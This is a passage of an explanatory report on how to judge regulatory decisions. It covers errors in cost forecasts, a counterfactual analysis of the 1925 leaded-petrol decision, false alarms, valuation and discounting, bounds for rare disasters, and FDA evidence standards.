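Forecasts of a rule's cost also rely on guesses about how companies will react. If a government adopts the rule, researchers can check the forecast against the measured cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) does this for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. In the 1999 draft, which covered 25 rules, 12 forecasts were too high and 6 too low, with a forecast counted as accurate if the measured cost was within 25 percent of it. Overestimates outnumber underestimates in both versions, but the ratio rose from 2 to 1 in the draft to almost 5 to 1 in the 2000 version, which had only three more rules.

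Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than expected. Some companies did not comply, or had less pollution to remove than the agency thought. In such cases the forecast probably overstated the benefits too. At least for rules from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. But agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

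Harrington and colleagues use an invented case to show that one forecast can be too high, too low and correct at once, depending on how cost is measured. An agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each to cut emissions from 100 units per plant to 25. Instead, 200 plants spend $100,000 each to cut emissions from 50 units per plant to 25. The total cost is $20 million, as forecast, and the cost per plant is half the forecast. But the plants remove 5,000 units of pollution instead of 7,500, so each unit removed costs $4,000 instead of about $2,670.

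New technology is one reason for overestimates, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Agencies sometimes publish the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one, or weaken a rule without updating the forecast. Companies also complain when a forecast is too low but have little reason to object when it is too high.

These comparisons cover direct compliance spending. Neither forecasts nor later measurements normally include discouraged investment or slower innovation. A finding that agencies overestimate costs therefore does not apply to unseen costs, such as products that never reached the market.

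Later reviews are more cautious about the direction of the errors. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways from those EPA had expected. Eleven of the studies concerned a single programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits, and few of the 28 measured total cost. Fraas and colleagues also point out that earlier reviews relied on small, overlapping samples, so the agreement among those reviews is weaker evidence than it seems.

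Forecasts of benefits have a similar record. A project by the research institute Resources for the Future checked 22 of them, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Ten were too high by at least 25 percent, six were roughly accurate and six were too low. Someone who lowers an agency's cost forecast because such forecasts tend to be high should consider lowering its benefit forecast too.

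Some reviewers average the ratio of forecast to actual cost, which can also exaggerate errors. If an agency forecasts $100 million for each of two rules, and one costs $50 million and the other $150 million, its forecasts are right on average. But the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the agency seems to overestimate costs by a third.

Nobody can make these comparisons for a rule that an agency dropped, and the forecasts for dropped rules may have different errors. Suppose two proposed rules would each cost $100 million and produce $110 million in benefits. The agency forecasts a cost of $80 million for one and $120 million for the other, so it adopts the first and drops the second. Researchers later find that the adopted rule cost more than forecast, but they never learn that the other forecast was too high. If agencies often drop rules because of their forecast cost, overestimates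 are probably more common among dropped rules than among adopted ones. For the same reason, agencies are more likely to have underestimated the benefits of the rules they dropped.

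## Reconstructing a historical decision not to regulate

Sometimes every similar country made the same choice, so there is no comparison group, and nobody collected the data needed for a model. A historian then has to work out from surviving documents what officials could have done differently and what would have followed.

Many historians distrust counterfactual arguments. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, notes that E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games", and agrees that people often construct counterfactuals to suit their politics. But anyone who says a decision caused harm is already claiming that a different decision would have caused less. It is better to state that claim openly, so that others can check it.

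### An America without railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel gave the best-known example of an explicit counterfactual in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He asked how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by boat and wagon, in the same quantities and between the same places. He called the difference the *social saving* from railroads. For farm products shipped between regions, his calculation runs as follows:

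| Change in cost without railroads | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Freight charges, which were lower by water | −38 |
| More cargo lost | +6 |
| Moving goods between boats and other transport | +16 |
| Longer wagon trips | +23 |
| Slow boats and frozen waterways | +48 |
| Waterway costs that freight charges did not cover | +18 |
| **Total** | **+73** |

This was about 0.6 percent of national output. After considering local shipments and other goods, Fogel concluded that the saving on all freight was probably below 5 percent.

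Without railroads, farmers and merchants would have settled closer to water, so the calculation overstates the loss in that respect. But boat owners in 1890 had to compete with railroads and might otherwise have charged more, so it may also understate the loss. A critic who doubts the freight charges can change them and recalculate the total.

Fogel added to his calculation the suggestion that without railroads, Americans would have developed motor vehicles earlier, and this drew the main logical objection. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years earlier should also predict railroads. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks Elster asks too much. To work out what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100, we change the speed and keep the laws of physics, and we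 don't need a theory of why the driver slowed down. Fogel's $73 million estimate does not depend on early cars, so Elster's objection matters only for claims about long-run growth.

### Six criteria

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, first published in 1996, Tetlock and Belkin (2020) use Elster's objection to illustrate one of their six criteria for a good counterfactual.

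| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| **Clarity** | Does the argument change one specified thing and predict a specified outcome? |
| **Logical consistency** | Can its assumptions all be true together, in a world where the change has happened? |
| **Historical consistency** | Does it alter as few established facts as possible? |
| **Theoretical consistency** | Does each step fit well-supported theory? |
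| **Statistical consistency** | Does each step fit well-supported statistical patterns? |
| **Projectability** | Do the same assumptions predict something else that we can check? |

The third criterion is also called the *minimal-rewrite rule*. Fogel's study does not meet it, since no small change to American history would have removed the railroads. Virmajoki argues that such a study can still show how much a cause contributed. But the criterion matters when judging officials, because it is unfair to blame them for not taking an option they never had. The historian should look for the last point at which a small change would have led to the regulation, and change only that.

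How the change comes about also matters. Virmajoki gives the example of a kitchen without oatmeal: if the children ate it, there is still bread for breakfast, but if nobody went shopping, there may be no bread either. Similarly, if a government bans a product because doctors have found many victims, there will probably also be lawsuits and frightened customers, which would reduce sales even without the ban. Levy adds that predictions should be fairly short-term, and that historians should ask who would have tried to return events to their original course.

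*Process tracing* checks such a story against documents. The historian lists every link from the decision to the outcome, then asks what evidence should exist if each link is real. Some evidence can rule a link out: if an agency had no power to ban a product, its officials can't have come close to banning it. Other evidence, such as a word-for-word record of a vote, can confirm a link almost by itself. A memoir written 30 years later is much weaker evidence, especially if its author had something to defend.

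### What people knew about leaded petrol in 1925

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", an abnormal burning of fuel that kept engineers from building more efficient engines. Leaded petrol went on sale on February 1, 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey later formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it.

The first warnings about the additive came before it went on sale. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that it was a serious menace to public health. He predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The head of the service's chemistry division opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and thought ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked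 the companies about safety, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that they had no experimental data.

In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and 35 others became severely ill. The federal Bureau of Mines then published a reassuring study of exhaust fumes. General Motors had paid for it, and a later contract gave the Ethyl company the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

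The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925, and the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the arguments. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated from carbon monoxide levels that someone who spent ten hours a day on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead. He assumed that every car used leaded petrol and that no lead stayed in the engine. He also cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

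Henderson's estimate implies roughly 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that a member of the committee appointed after the conference put the average at 0.02 micrograms, based on a company test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In 1961, a study of three cities found 1.4 to 25 micrograms. (Kovarik's article prints milligrams, which must be an error.) Henderson's estimate was therefore too high, at least for typical streets, but the committee member's was much further off.

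Health officers at the conference had looked for victims and found none. In Detroit, they interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of 11 months. Nine had been ill and one blamed the petrol, but he withdrew the claim when questioned further. Eleven Ohio cities also reported no cases. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that lead builds up slowly and usually causes no striking symptoms. Henderson thought that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. If Hamilton and Henderson were right, the surveys would have found few cases even if the fuel was harming people.

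### Which alternatives existed

The companies' own evidence contradicts their public claim that leaded petrol had no substitute. Frank Howard of Standard Oil told the conference that in 1923, blends containing benzol made up 70 percent of the motor fuel used in Baltimore. Benzol, now usually called benzene, also prevents knock. Later that year, according to Kovarik, Howard wrote privately that benzol blends were at least as good as leaded petrol.

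Benzol was also dangerous. Howard himself called it a cumulative poison that causes anaemia, and it is now known to cause leukaemia. A Baltimore health official said his department had never checked whether the blends were making people ill.

Alcohol was safer than lead, and Kovarik writes that a blend of 10 to 20 percent alcohol worked as well and that two dozen countries used alcohol in fuel. Ford reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, so a gallon of blended fuel would have contained 1 to 4 cents' worth of alcohol, which would have replaced some of the petrol. Treating a gallon with lead cost about a cent. Supply would have been a larger problem than price. Americans were expected to use 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, so a 10 percent blend for every car would have required 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year while Prohibition was in force.

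But not every car needed such a blend, and refiners were already learning to make petrol that knocked less. A ban in 1926 would probably have made fuel somewhat more expensive and delayed high-compression engines. The documents don't support the claim that a ban would have stopped the development of the car.

### How close the United States came to a ban

A federal ban in 1926 was unlikely because it would have required a new law. The Surgeon General opened the conference by saying that no federal law gave his service authority over the sale of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Henderson, one of the fuel's fiercest opponents, wanted Congress to change this, but he did not insist on more than power to investigate and advise.

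States and cities did have the power to ban sales, and some used it. Kovarik lists New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey. Rosner and Markowitz add New York State, but its health commissioner told the conference that the state had forbidden only the concentrated additive and allowed the diluted fuel under restrictions. Henderson (1925) had complained in a letter that this decision, made on February 2, virtually authorised sales to the public. If the state ever had a full ban, it had ended by that date.

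The sources also disagree about when the company stopped selling the fuel. Rosner and Markowitz write that it announced the suspension at the end of the conference. But speakers there said sales had already stopped, and the committee later gave the date as May 5. Two health officials proposed a resolution asking that distribution stop until a committee had reported. Howard objected strongly to the conference taking such action. The delegates then unanimously praised the company's decision to stop temporarily, so the pause remained voluntary.

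The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio. Drivers who used leaded petrol showed no more signs of absorbing lead than other drivers did. Among men who worked in garages or handled fuel, 15 percent of those exposed to leaded petrol were excreting relatively large amounts of lead, compared with 6 percent of those who were not. The unexposed group had only 21 men, so 6 percent is about one man. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban if states regulated the fuel properly. It warned that longer use might lead to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and asked for the research to continue at public expense. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-ethyl Lead Investigation* then offered the states a common set of rules.

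A different report from the committee is therefore the smallest change that could have produced a ban. Suppose the committee had written that two years of exposure was too short to judge, and had advised the states to keep the fuel off sale. New York's health commissioner expected most health officials to accept the Surgeon General's opinion. The company's representative also said the company had promised to stop selling the fuel if there was any sign of a public hazard. These statements make it plausible that the suspension would have lasted longer and that some states would then have banned the fuel.

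They don't make a permanent national ban likely. Howard also told the conference that only proof, not fear, should stop the product. According to Rosner and Markowitz, most public health experts wanted evidence of actual harm before banning it. Even New York City's ban ended after a little over three years.

### The harm of lead and the harm a ban would have averted

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or roughly 2.6 points each. The harm that a ban in 1926 would have averted could be much smaller than this total.

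Children also took in lead from paint, pipes and food, which a ban on leaded petrol would not have affected. State bans would have covered only part of the country, and any ban might have ended early. Substitutes such as benzol would have done some harm too. Suppose, as an invented example, that all childhood lead did 100 units of harm and that 70 of them came from petrol.

- A permanent national ban with a harmless substitute would have averted all 70.
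- Bans covering half of the harm from petrol would have averted 35.
- If a fifth of that harm occurred before 1946, and the states lifted their bans then, the bans would have averted 7.
- If the substitute did 1 unit of harm, the bans would have averted 6 overall.

The length of a ban is probably the hardest of these to estimate. The Ethyl company had a strong incentive to keep trying to overturn it. The US Navy told the conference that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory fuel it had for aircraft, and Henderson said that the proposed pause would not cover aeroplanes. Production for aircraft would therefore have continued, making it easier to reintroduce leaded fuel for cars. But each extra year of the ban would have given refiners a reason to invest in other ways of preventing knock, leaving less demand for lead when the ban ended.

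The racing fuel study can't supply the missing figure, since its estimate of deaths per gram can't hold for lead in general.

Whether the officials made a reasonable decision is a separate question. Levy describes the evidence for *hindsight bias*, the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1925, doctors knew that lead accumulates in the body, and they had been told that the surveys would miss mild cases. They did not know that small amounts lower children's intelligence, and the committee examined only adult men. The committee's decision not to recommend a ban is easier to defend than what followed. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the government never did the further studies the committee requested, and the Ethyl company and its scientists did the later research instead.

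### Ignored warnings and false alarms

Leaded petrol is a famous case because the warnings proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a chapter on it. The first volume (2001) covered 14 well-known hazards, including asbestos and CFCs. Such histories show how officials come to ignore good evidence, but not how often warnings turn out to be right, because products that people worried about needlessly rarely get a chapter.

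The editors of the first volume also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and interviews, and judged four of them to be false alarms.

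A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that had led to no regulation, cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, or measures that reduced one risk while increasing another. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published an earlier version of the analysis in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*.

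The four cases they upheld are an odd group. In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 it began vaccinating the whole population against swine flu, but the epidemic never came. In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and for years it was reluctant to allow food irradiation.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their evidence can't support this, because neither set of cases is a fair sample. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, several by critics of regulation. The result does show that those critics often chose poor examples, but we can't infer from it what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken.

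The definition also excludes much of what critics complain about. A Cambridge Network article on the agency's report describes their fear that precaution will destroy new technologies. An expensive rule can do that even if it addresses a real but small risk. Hansen and Tickner mention this kind of over-regulation at the start of their chapter, but then count only risks that did not exist. Unsettled cases also count against the critics, although some may prove to be false alarms.

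A false alarm can still be a good decision, so the absence of a swine flu epidemic does not prove that officials were wrong to prepare for one. They expected the vaccination programme to cost $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had no side effects and prevented the whole cost of another pandemic, the programme would have been worth its price at a pandemic risk of about 2 percent, using the 1957 cost, or 3.5 percent, using the 1968 cost. The true threshold was higher because the vaccinations caused some deaths and the vaccine would not have worked perfectly.

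### Drawing a fair sample of dropped proposals

A researcher who wants to know how often governments are wrong to drop a rule should begin with a complete list of dropped proposals. In the United States, the Unified Agenda, a regular government list of planned regulations, also records proposals that agencies have withdrawn. The researcher could choose 300 at random from all the safety proposals withdrawn between, say, 1990 and 2005, including those nobody remembers.

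To limit hindsight bias, one group of reviewers would read only the documents available on the day of the decision and judge whether dropping the rule was reasonable. Another group would estimate the costs the rule would have imposed and the harm it would have averted over the next 20 years, applying the same standard of proof to both. They would assume the smallest plausible change to events that would have led to the rule's adoption. The researcher would also draw a similar sample of rules that agencies adopted, to measure the opposite mistake of adopting a rule that should have been dropped.

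Suppose the reviewers find that dropping the rule was a mistake in 12 of the 300 cases, and that 30 others are too uncertain to judge. The share of mistakes in the sample is then between 4 and 14 percent, depending on how many of the uncertain cases were mistakes. Sampling error widens that range. Even if the reviewers decided that none of the 30 was a mistake, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 7 percent.

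Such a list would still leave out warnings that never became proposals. It would not have included leaded petrol, because no federal agency had the power to propose a ban. To include such cases, the researcher would also have to sample warnings, for instance by drawing letters at random from the Surgeon General's files and finding out what became of each substance they mention.

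## Weighing both sides when data are thin and disasters are rare

After estimating the harm a dropped rule would have prevented and the costs it would have imposed, an analyst still has to compare them. The harm may be measured in deaths and the costs in hours or missing products, so the comparison needs a common unit, usually money.

### Lives, hours and dollars

To put a money value on preventing deaths, economists look at what people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $96 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9.6 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) used this amount as the *value of a statistical life*.

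NHTSA, part of that department, valued an hour of truck travel at $17.50 when it proposed the speed cap. At these values, preventing one death is worth about 550,000 hours. A 65 mph cap would add 46 million hours of travel each year, which are worth as much as preventing 84 deaths. NHTSA expected the cap to save 63 to 214 lives a year. At the low end of that range, the lives saved would not outweigh the lost time on their own, and the case for the cap relied on other benefits, such as fuel savings.

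In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.1 million and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The extra hours would be worth as much as preventing 155 deaths at the lower value and 62 at the higher value.

The method of valuation can matter even more. Hollingsworth and Rudik valued each death from leaded racing fuel at about $550,000, because they counted only about four lost years of life per death. At $9.6 million per death, the annual harm would be about $38 billion instead of $2.2 billion. An analyst should use the same method for the deaths a rule prevents and any deaths it causes, for example by delaying a medicine.

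Analysts also discount future costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, keeps a database of what rules cost and save. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, the database discounts these amounts at 7 percent a year, so a $200 million cost counts as $187 million if it starts a year later. The rate matters most for distant effects. Averting $1 billion of harm 30 years from now is worth $552 million today at 2 percent, but $131 million at 7 percent.

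The 2 percent discount rate comes from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, which OMB has revoked. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that EPA has since removed a link to the guidance containing that rate. A high discount rate makes a rule look worse if its costs come early and its benefits late, as with rules on lead or the ozone layer. But it also reduces the estimated present value of unseen costs that build up slowly, such as lost innovation.

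A total can hide who gains and who loses. Suppose a rule costs a million poor people $100 each and saves a million rich people $120 each. The total is a gain of $20 million, but if each dollar counts 1.5 times as much for the poor group, it becomes a loss of $30 million. Economists disagree about using such weights. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine experts who reviewed the 2023 changes to Circular A-4 thought key changes on discounting and distribution were unwise. An analyst can avoid choosing weights by listing each group's gains and losses next to the total.

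### Ranges instead of single numbers

Many of the estimates in such an account are uncertain, but official analyses often give a single figure. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude". *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes how the Congressional Budget Office predicted in 2010 that a health care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter gave no margin of error for that figure, but for the following decade it gave only a "broad range". Manski sees no reason to think the forecast becomes uncertain only after the first ten years.

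Charles Manski proposes starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reporting the range of answers they allow, and then showing how stronger assumptions narrow that range. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

For example, suppose 100 factories have at most one accident each per year. Forty are in a state that requires a safety device, and 2 of them (5 percent) have an accident. The other 60 are in a state without the rule, and 9 of them (15 percent) have one. How many accidents would the rule have averted among the 60?

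| Assumption about the 60 factories | Accidents with the device | Accidents averted |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 to 60 | −51 to 9 |
| **The device never causes an accident** | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| **With the device, their accident rate would be within 5 percentage points of the other state's** | 0 to 6 | 3 to 9 |
| **With the device, their accident rate would equal the other state's** | 3 | 6 |

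The first row uses the worst-case method that Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). Nobody saw the 60 factories operate with the device, so the data allow anything from no accidents to an accident at every one. Studying 10,000 factories in the same proportions would give the same range of percentages. As Manski noted in his *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a science prize, large samples remove statistical error, but they don't make precise predictions credible when the data are weak.

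A range can be enough to settle a decision. If the device costs $4 million for all 60 factories and each accident costs $2 million, the rule recovers its cost if it averts 2 accidents. Anyone who accepts the third assumption can support the rule without knowing exactly how many accidents it would avert.

If the device costs $10 million, the rule has to avert 5 accidents to break even, and the range of 3 to 9 no longer shows whether it would. Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Adopting the rule would lose $4 million if it averted only 3 accidents, while rejecting it would forgo $8 million if it would have averted 9, so the minimax-regret choice is to adopt it. This method uses only the extremes, so it could be a poor guide if there were good reason to think the true number was close to 3.

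The same approach shows how much the estimate for the triplicate prescription forms depends on its assumptions. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe three common assumptions that can each supply a missing outcome. Applied to the states without the form, they give these results:

- If overdose deaths with the form would have stayed at their earlier level, the form would have averted 1.57 deaths per 100,000 a year.
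- If they would have matched the level in states with the form, it would have caused an extra 0.48.
- If they would have changed by as much as in states with the form, it would have averted 1.29.

The third assumption, parallel trends, has the best support here. An analyst who doubts that it holds exactly could allow the two changes to differ by up to 0.5 deaths per 100,000. The estimate of deaths averted by the form would then range from 0.79 to 1.79 per 100,000. Manski and Pepper (2018) used limits of this kind in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* to study laws that let people carry handguns.

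Clients usually need to make a decision, and when a range leaves that decision open, reporting a single number instead hides the assumption that would settle it. Jerry Hausman, who estimated the cost of delaying voice mail, objected to ranges when Manski presented his first results in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

### Disasters that have not happened

Ranges are especially wide for disasters that have never occurred. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

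(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 20 years without a disaster, the upper bound on the annual chance of one is about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence (the 3/n shortcut gives 15) and about 21 percent at 99 percent confidence. Twenty years is too short to rule out a chance that high at those confidence levels, but that doesn't mean the chance is likely to be that high.

Medical researchers use the same formula when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show a drug is safe, and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A major disaster would be hard to miss, so the main problem is the length of the record. Even a long record may mislead if the danger has changed. If a technology became ten times as common in the last five years,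 the disaster-free years before that are weak evidence about its present risk.

Now suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself on average if

½ × p × $1 trillion > $2 billion,

which means p > 0.4 percent a year. To get the upper bound below 0.4 percent, we would need about 3 / 0.004 = 750 quiet years. With only 20, the rule's expected effect could be anything from a loss of $2 billion a year to a gain of about $68 billion.

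Twenty years without a disaster are also almost no help in deciding whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. The chance of such a run is 92 percent if the yearly probability of disaster is 0.4 percent, and 99 percent if it is 0.04 percent. The rule would just break even in the first case but cost ten times its expected benefit in the second.

Some people prefer a best guess to an upper bound. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century formula puts the chance of a disaster next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one, which is 4.5 percent after 20 years and 0.4 percent after 248. But the formula assumes that, before any data are seen, every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, which is hard to defend for a trillion-dollar disaster.

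The break-even point also depends on the estimated cost and effectiveness of the rule. If missing products and other unseen costs raise the total to $10 billion a year, the rule pays only if p exceeds 2 percent. If the rule also reduces the risk by a tenth instead of half, p has to exceed 10 percent, and 30 quiet years would rule out a p that high. For disasters confined to one place, an analyst can combine records from different countries. Twenty quiet years in each of 50 countries count as 1,000 quiet years, if the countries are independent and face the same risk.

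Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the probability from smaller events that do happen. Suppose a plant explodes only if it loses power and both of its backup pumps fail. It loses power in one year out of ten, and each pump fails in a fifth of tests. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of an explosion is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 percent.

If the first pump has a 2 percent chance of failing, and whatever stops it also stops the second 80 percent of the time, the chance that both fail is 1.6 percent. Testing the pumps separately would not reveal this connection. Models of catastrophic AI risk also have to make an assumption about how one failure affects the next.

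### Acting now or waiting for information

With a probability in hand, the simplest approach is to choose the option with the best average outcome. Dominitz and Manski give the formula for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Treatment is better if the chance of illness exceeds

a / (a + b)

where a is the harm that treatment does to a healthy patient and b is its net benefit to a sick one. Suppose a rule costs $20 billion and averts $50 billion of harm if a suspected hazard is real. Then a is 20 and b is 30, so the government should act if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 40 percent.

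That formula compares acting now with never acting. If a study will show within a year whether the hazard is real, the government can also wait and adopt the rule only if the study confirms it is. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The table shows the average net benefit in billions of dollars, assuming a 50 percent chance that the hazard is real.

| Situation | Act now | Wait a year |
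|---|---|---|
| **The government can't recover the rule's cost; waiting forfeits $5 billion of averted harm** | 5 | 12.5 |
| **The government can't recover the rule's cost; waiting forfeits $35 billion** | 5 | 0 |
| **Repeal after a year limits the cost to $2 billion; waiting forfeits $5 billion** | 14 | 12.5 |

In the first situation, waiting is better because it avoids spending $20 billion on a hazard that may not exist. In the second, most of the harm would happen during the year of study, and by then the rule would no longer be worth its cost. In the third, the government can act now and repeal the rule if the study finds no danger. The government therefore has a reason to wait when a rule's costs are irreversible, but a reason to act early when the harm is.

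Waiting has option value only if somebody does the research. In 1926 the Surgeon General's committee on leaded petrol asked for further studies at public expense, but the government never carried them out.

Sometimes a product also has to be in use before anyone can learn about it. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this argument about medicines in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. Doctors continue to collect evidence about a drug after the FDA approves it, so the agency can correct a mistaken approval, but a mistaken refusal usually goes uncorrected. This is a good reason to approve some drugs earlier, though it is weaker when the harm is permanent. Thalidomide's makers withdrew it only after it had injured thousands of children.

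### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is that a government should not wait for proof of harm before acting against a serious danger. In weaker versions, the principle is only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, while stronger versions place the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a product.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution has risks too. Banning a pesticide may expose people to disease, and delaying a drug may leave patients to die. If the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it can forbid both a product and a ban on it. People can then use the principle to support a particular policy only by ignoring some of the risks. This is a serious objection to the stronger versions of the principle, but the weaker ones still allow a government to compare risks on both sides.

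One reply is that some options are more prone to bad surprises than others. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who consider a choice between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the cost of the less familiar option.

Dominitz and Manski turn this into a calculation by adding a "none of the above" possibility to the known ones and giving it a weight. Suppose allowing a product comes out $3 billion better in an analysis of known risks, but a ban would be $10 billion to $40 billion better in an unforeseen situation. With a weight of 0.05, the ban's weighted advantage is at most $2 billion, so the government should allow the product. At 0.5, the advantage is at least $5 billion, so the government should ban the product. At 0.1, it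 is between $1 billion and $4 billion, which could be more or less than $3 billion, so the calculation gives no clear answer.

The reply works only if we have reason to expect worse surprises from the product than from the ban. That is plausible for a chemical that stays in the environment for centuries, but less so for voice mail or mobile phones, which regulators delayed and which proved more popular than even AT&T had expected. Nobody has a reliable way to choose the weight. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision makers can choose one.

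### How much evidence should a new drug need?

Drug trials allow a more exact comparison of the two mistakes, approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be to minimize the total harm from both mistakes. They found that it should be 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual standard, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the standard.

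An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains the method and gives slightly different figures. It measures both mistakes in units of health, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia counts as 0.005, for example, and the last phase of an untreated cancer as 0.519. The cost of rejecting an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease:

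severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

This formula counts each year with a disability in proportion to the disability's severity. Applying the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07 per patient, which is used as the measure of harm from approving a useless drug.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
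|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| **Hypertensive heart disease** | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| **Ischaemic heart disease** | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, a trial of the recommended size would reject only 1.2 percent of effective drugs. If the FDA applied the usual 2.5 percent standard to the same trial, it would reject about 19 percent of them. Adding each chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost gives

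0.07 × 0.279 + 0.71 × 0.012 = 0.028 with the looser standard, and

0.07 × 0.025 + 0.71 × 0.19 = 0.137 with the usual one.

The usual standard therefore does about five times as much harm in a trial of that size. A larger trial would reject fewer effective drugs, but patients would wait longer for the results. In the model, the delay from every 1,000 extra patients in each half of the trial does 4 percent as much harm as never having an effective drug. For a disease as deadly as pancreatic cancer, it is better to run a smaller trial and accept more uncertainty.

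In 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil argued that only proof of harm should stop leaded petrol. If regulators instead weigh both sides, the evidence they need for a ban depends on how harmful the fuel might be and how much it would cost to do without it.

FEE's article argues that the model still underestimates the harm caused by caution, partly because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs at all. It adds that a disease can be much worse for some patients than for the average one. A man with an aggressive prostate cancer might reasonably want a looser standard than 1.2 percent.

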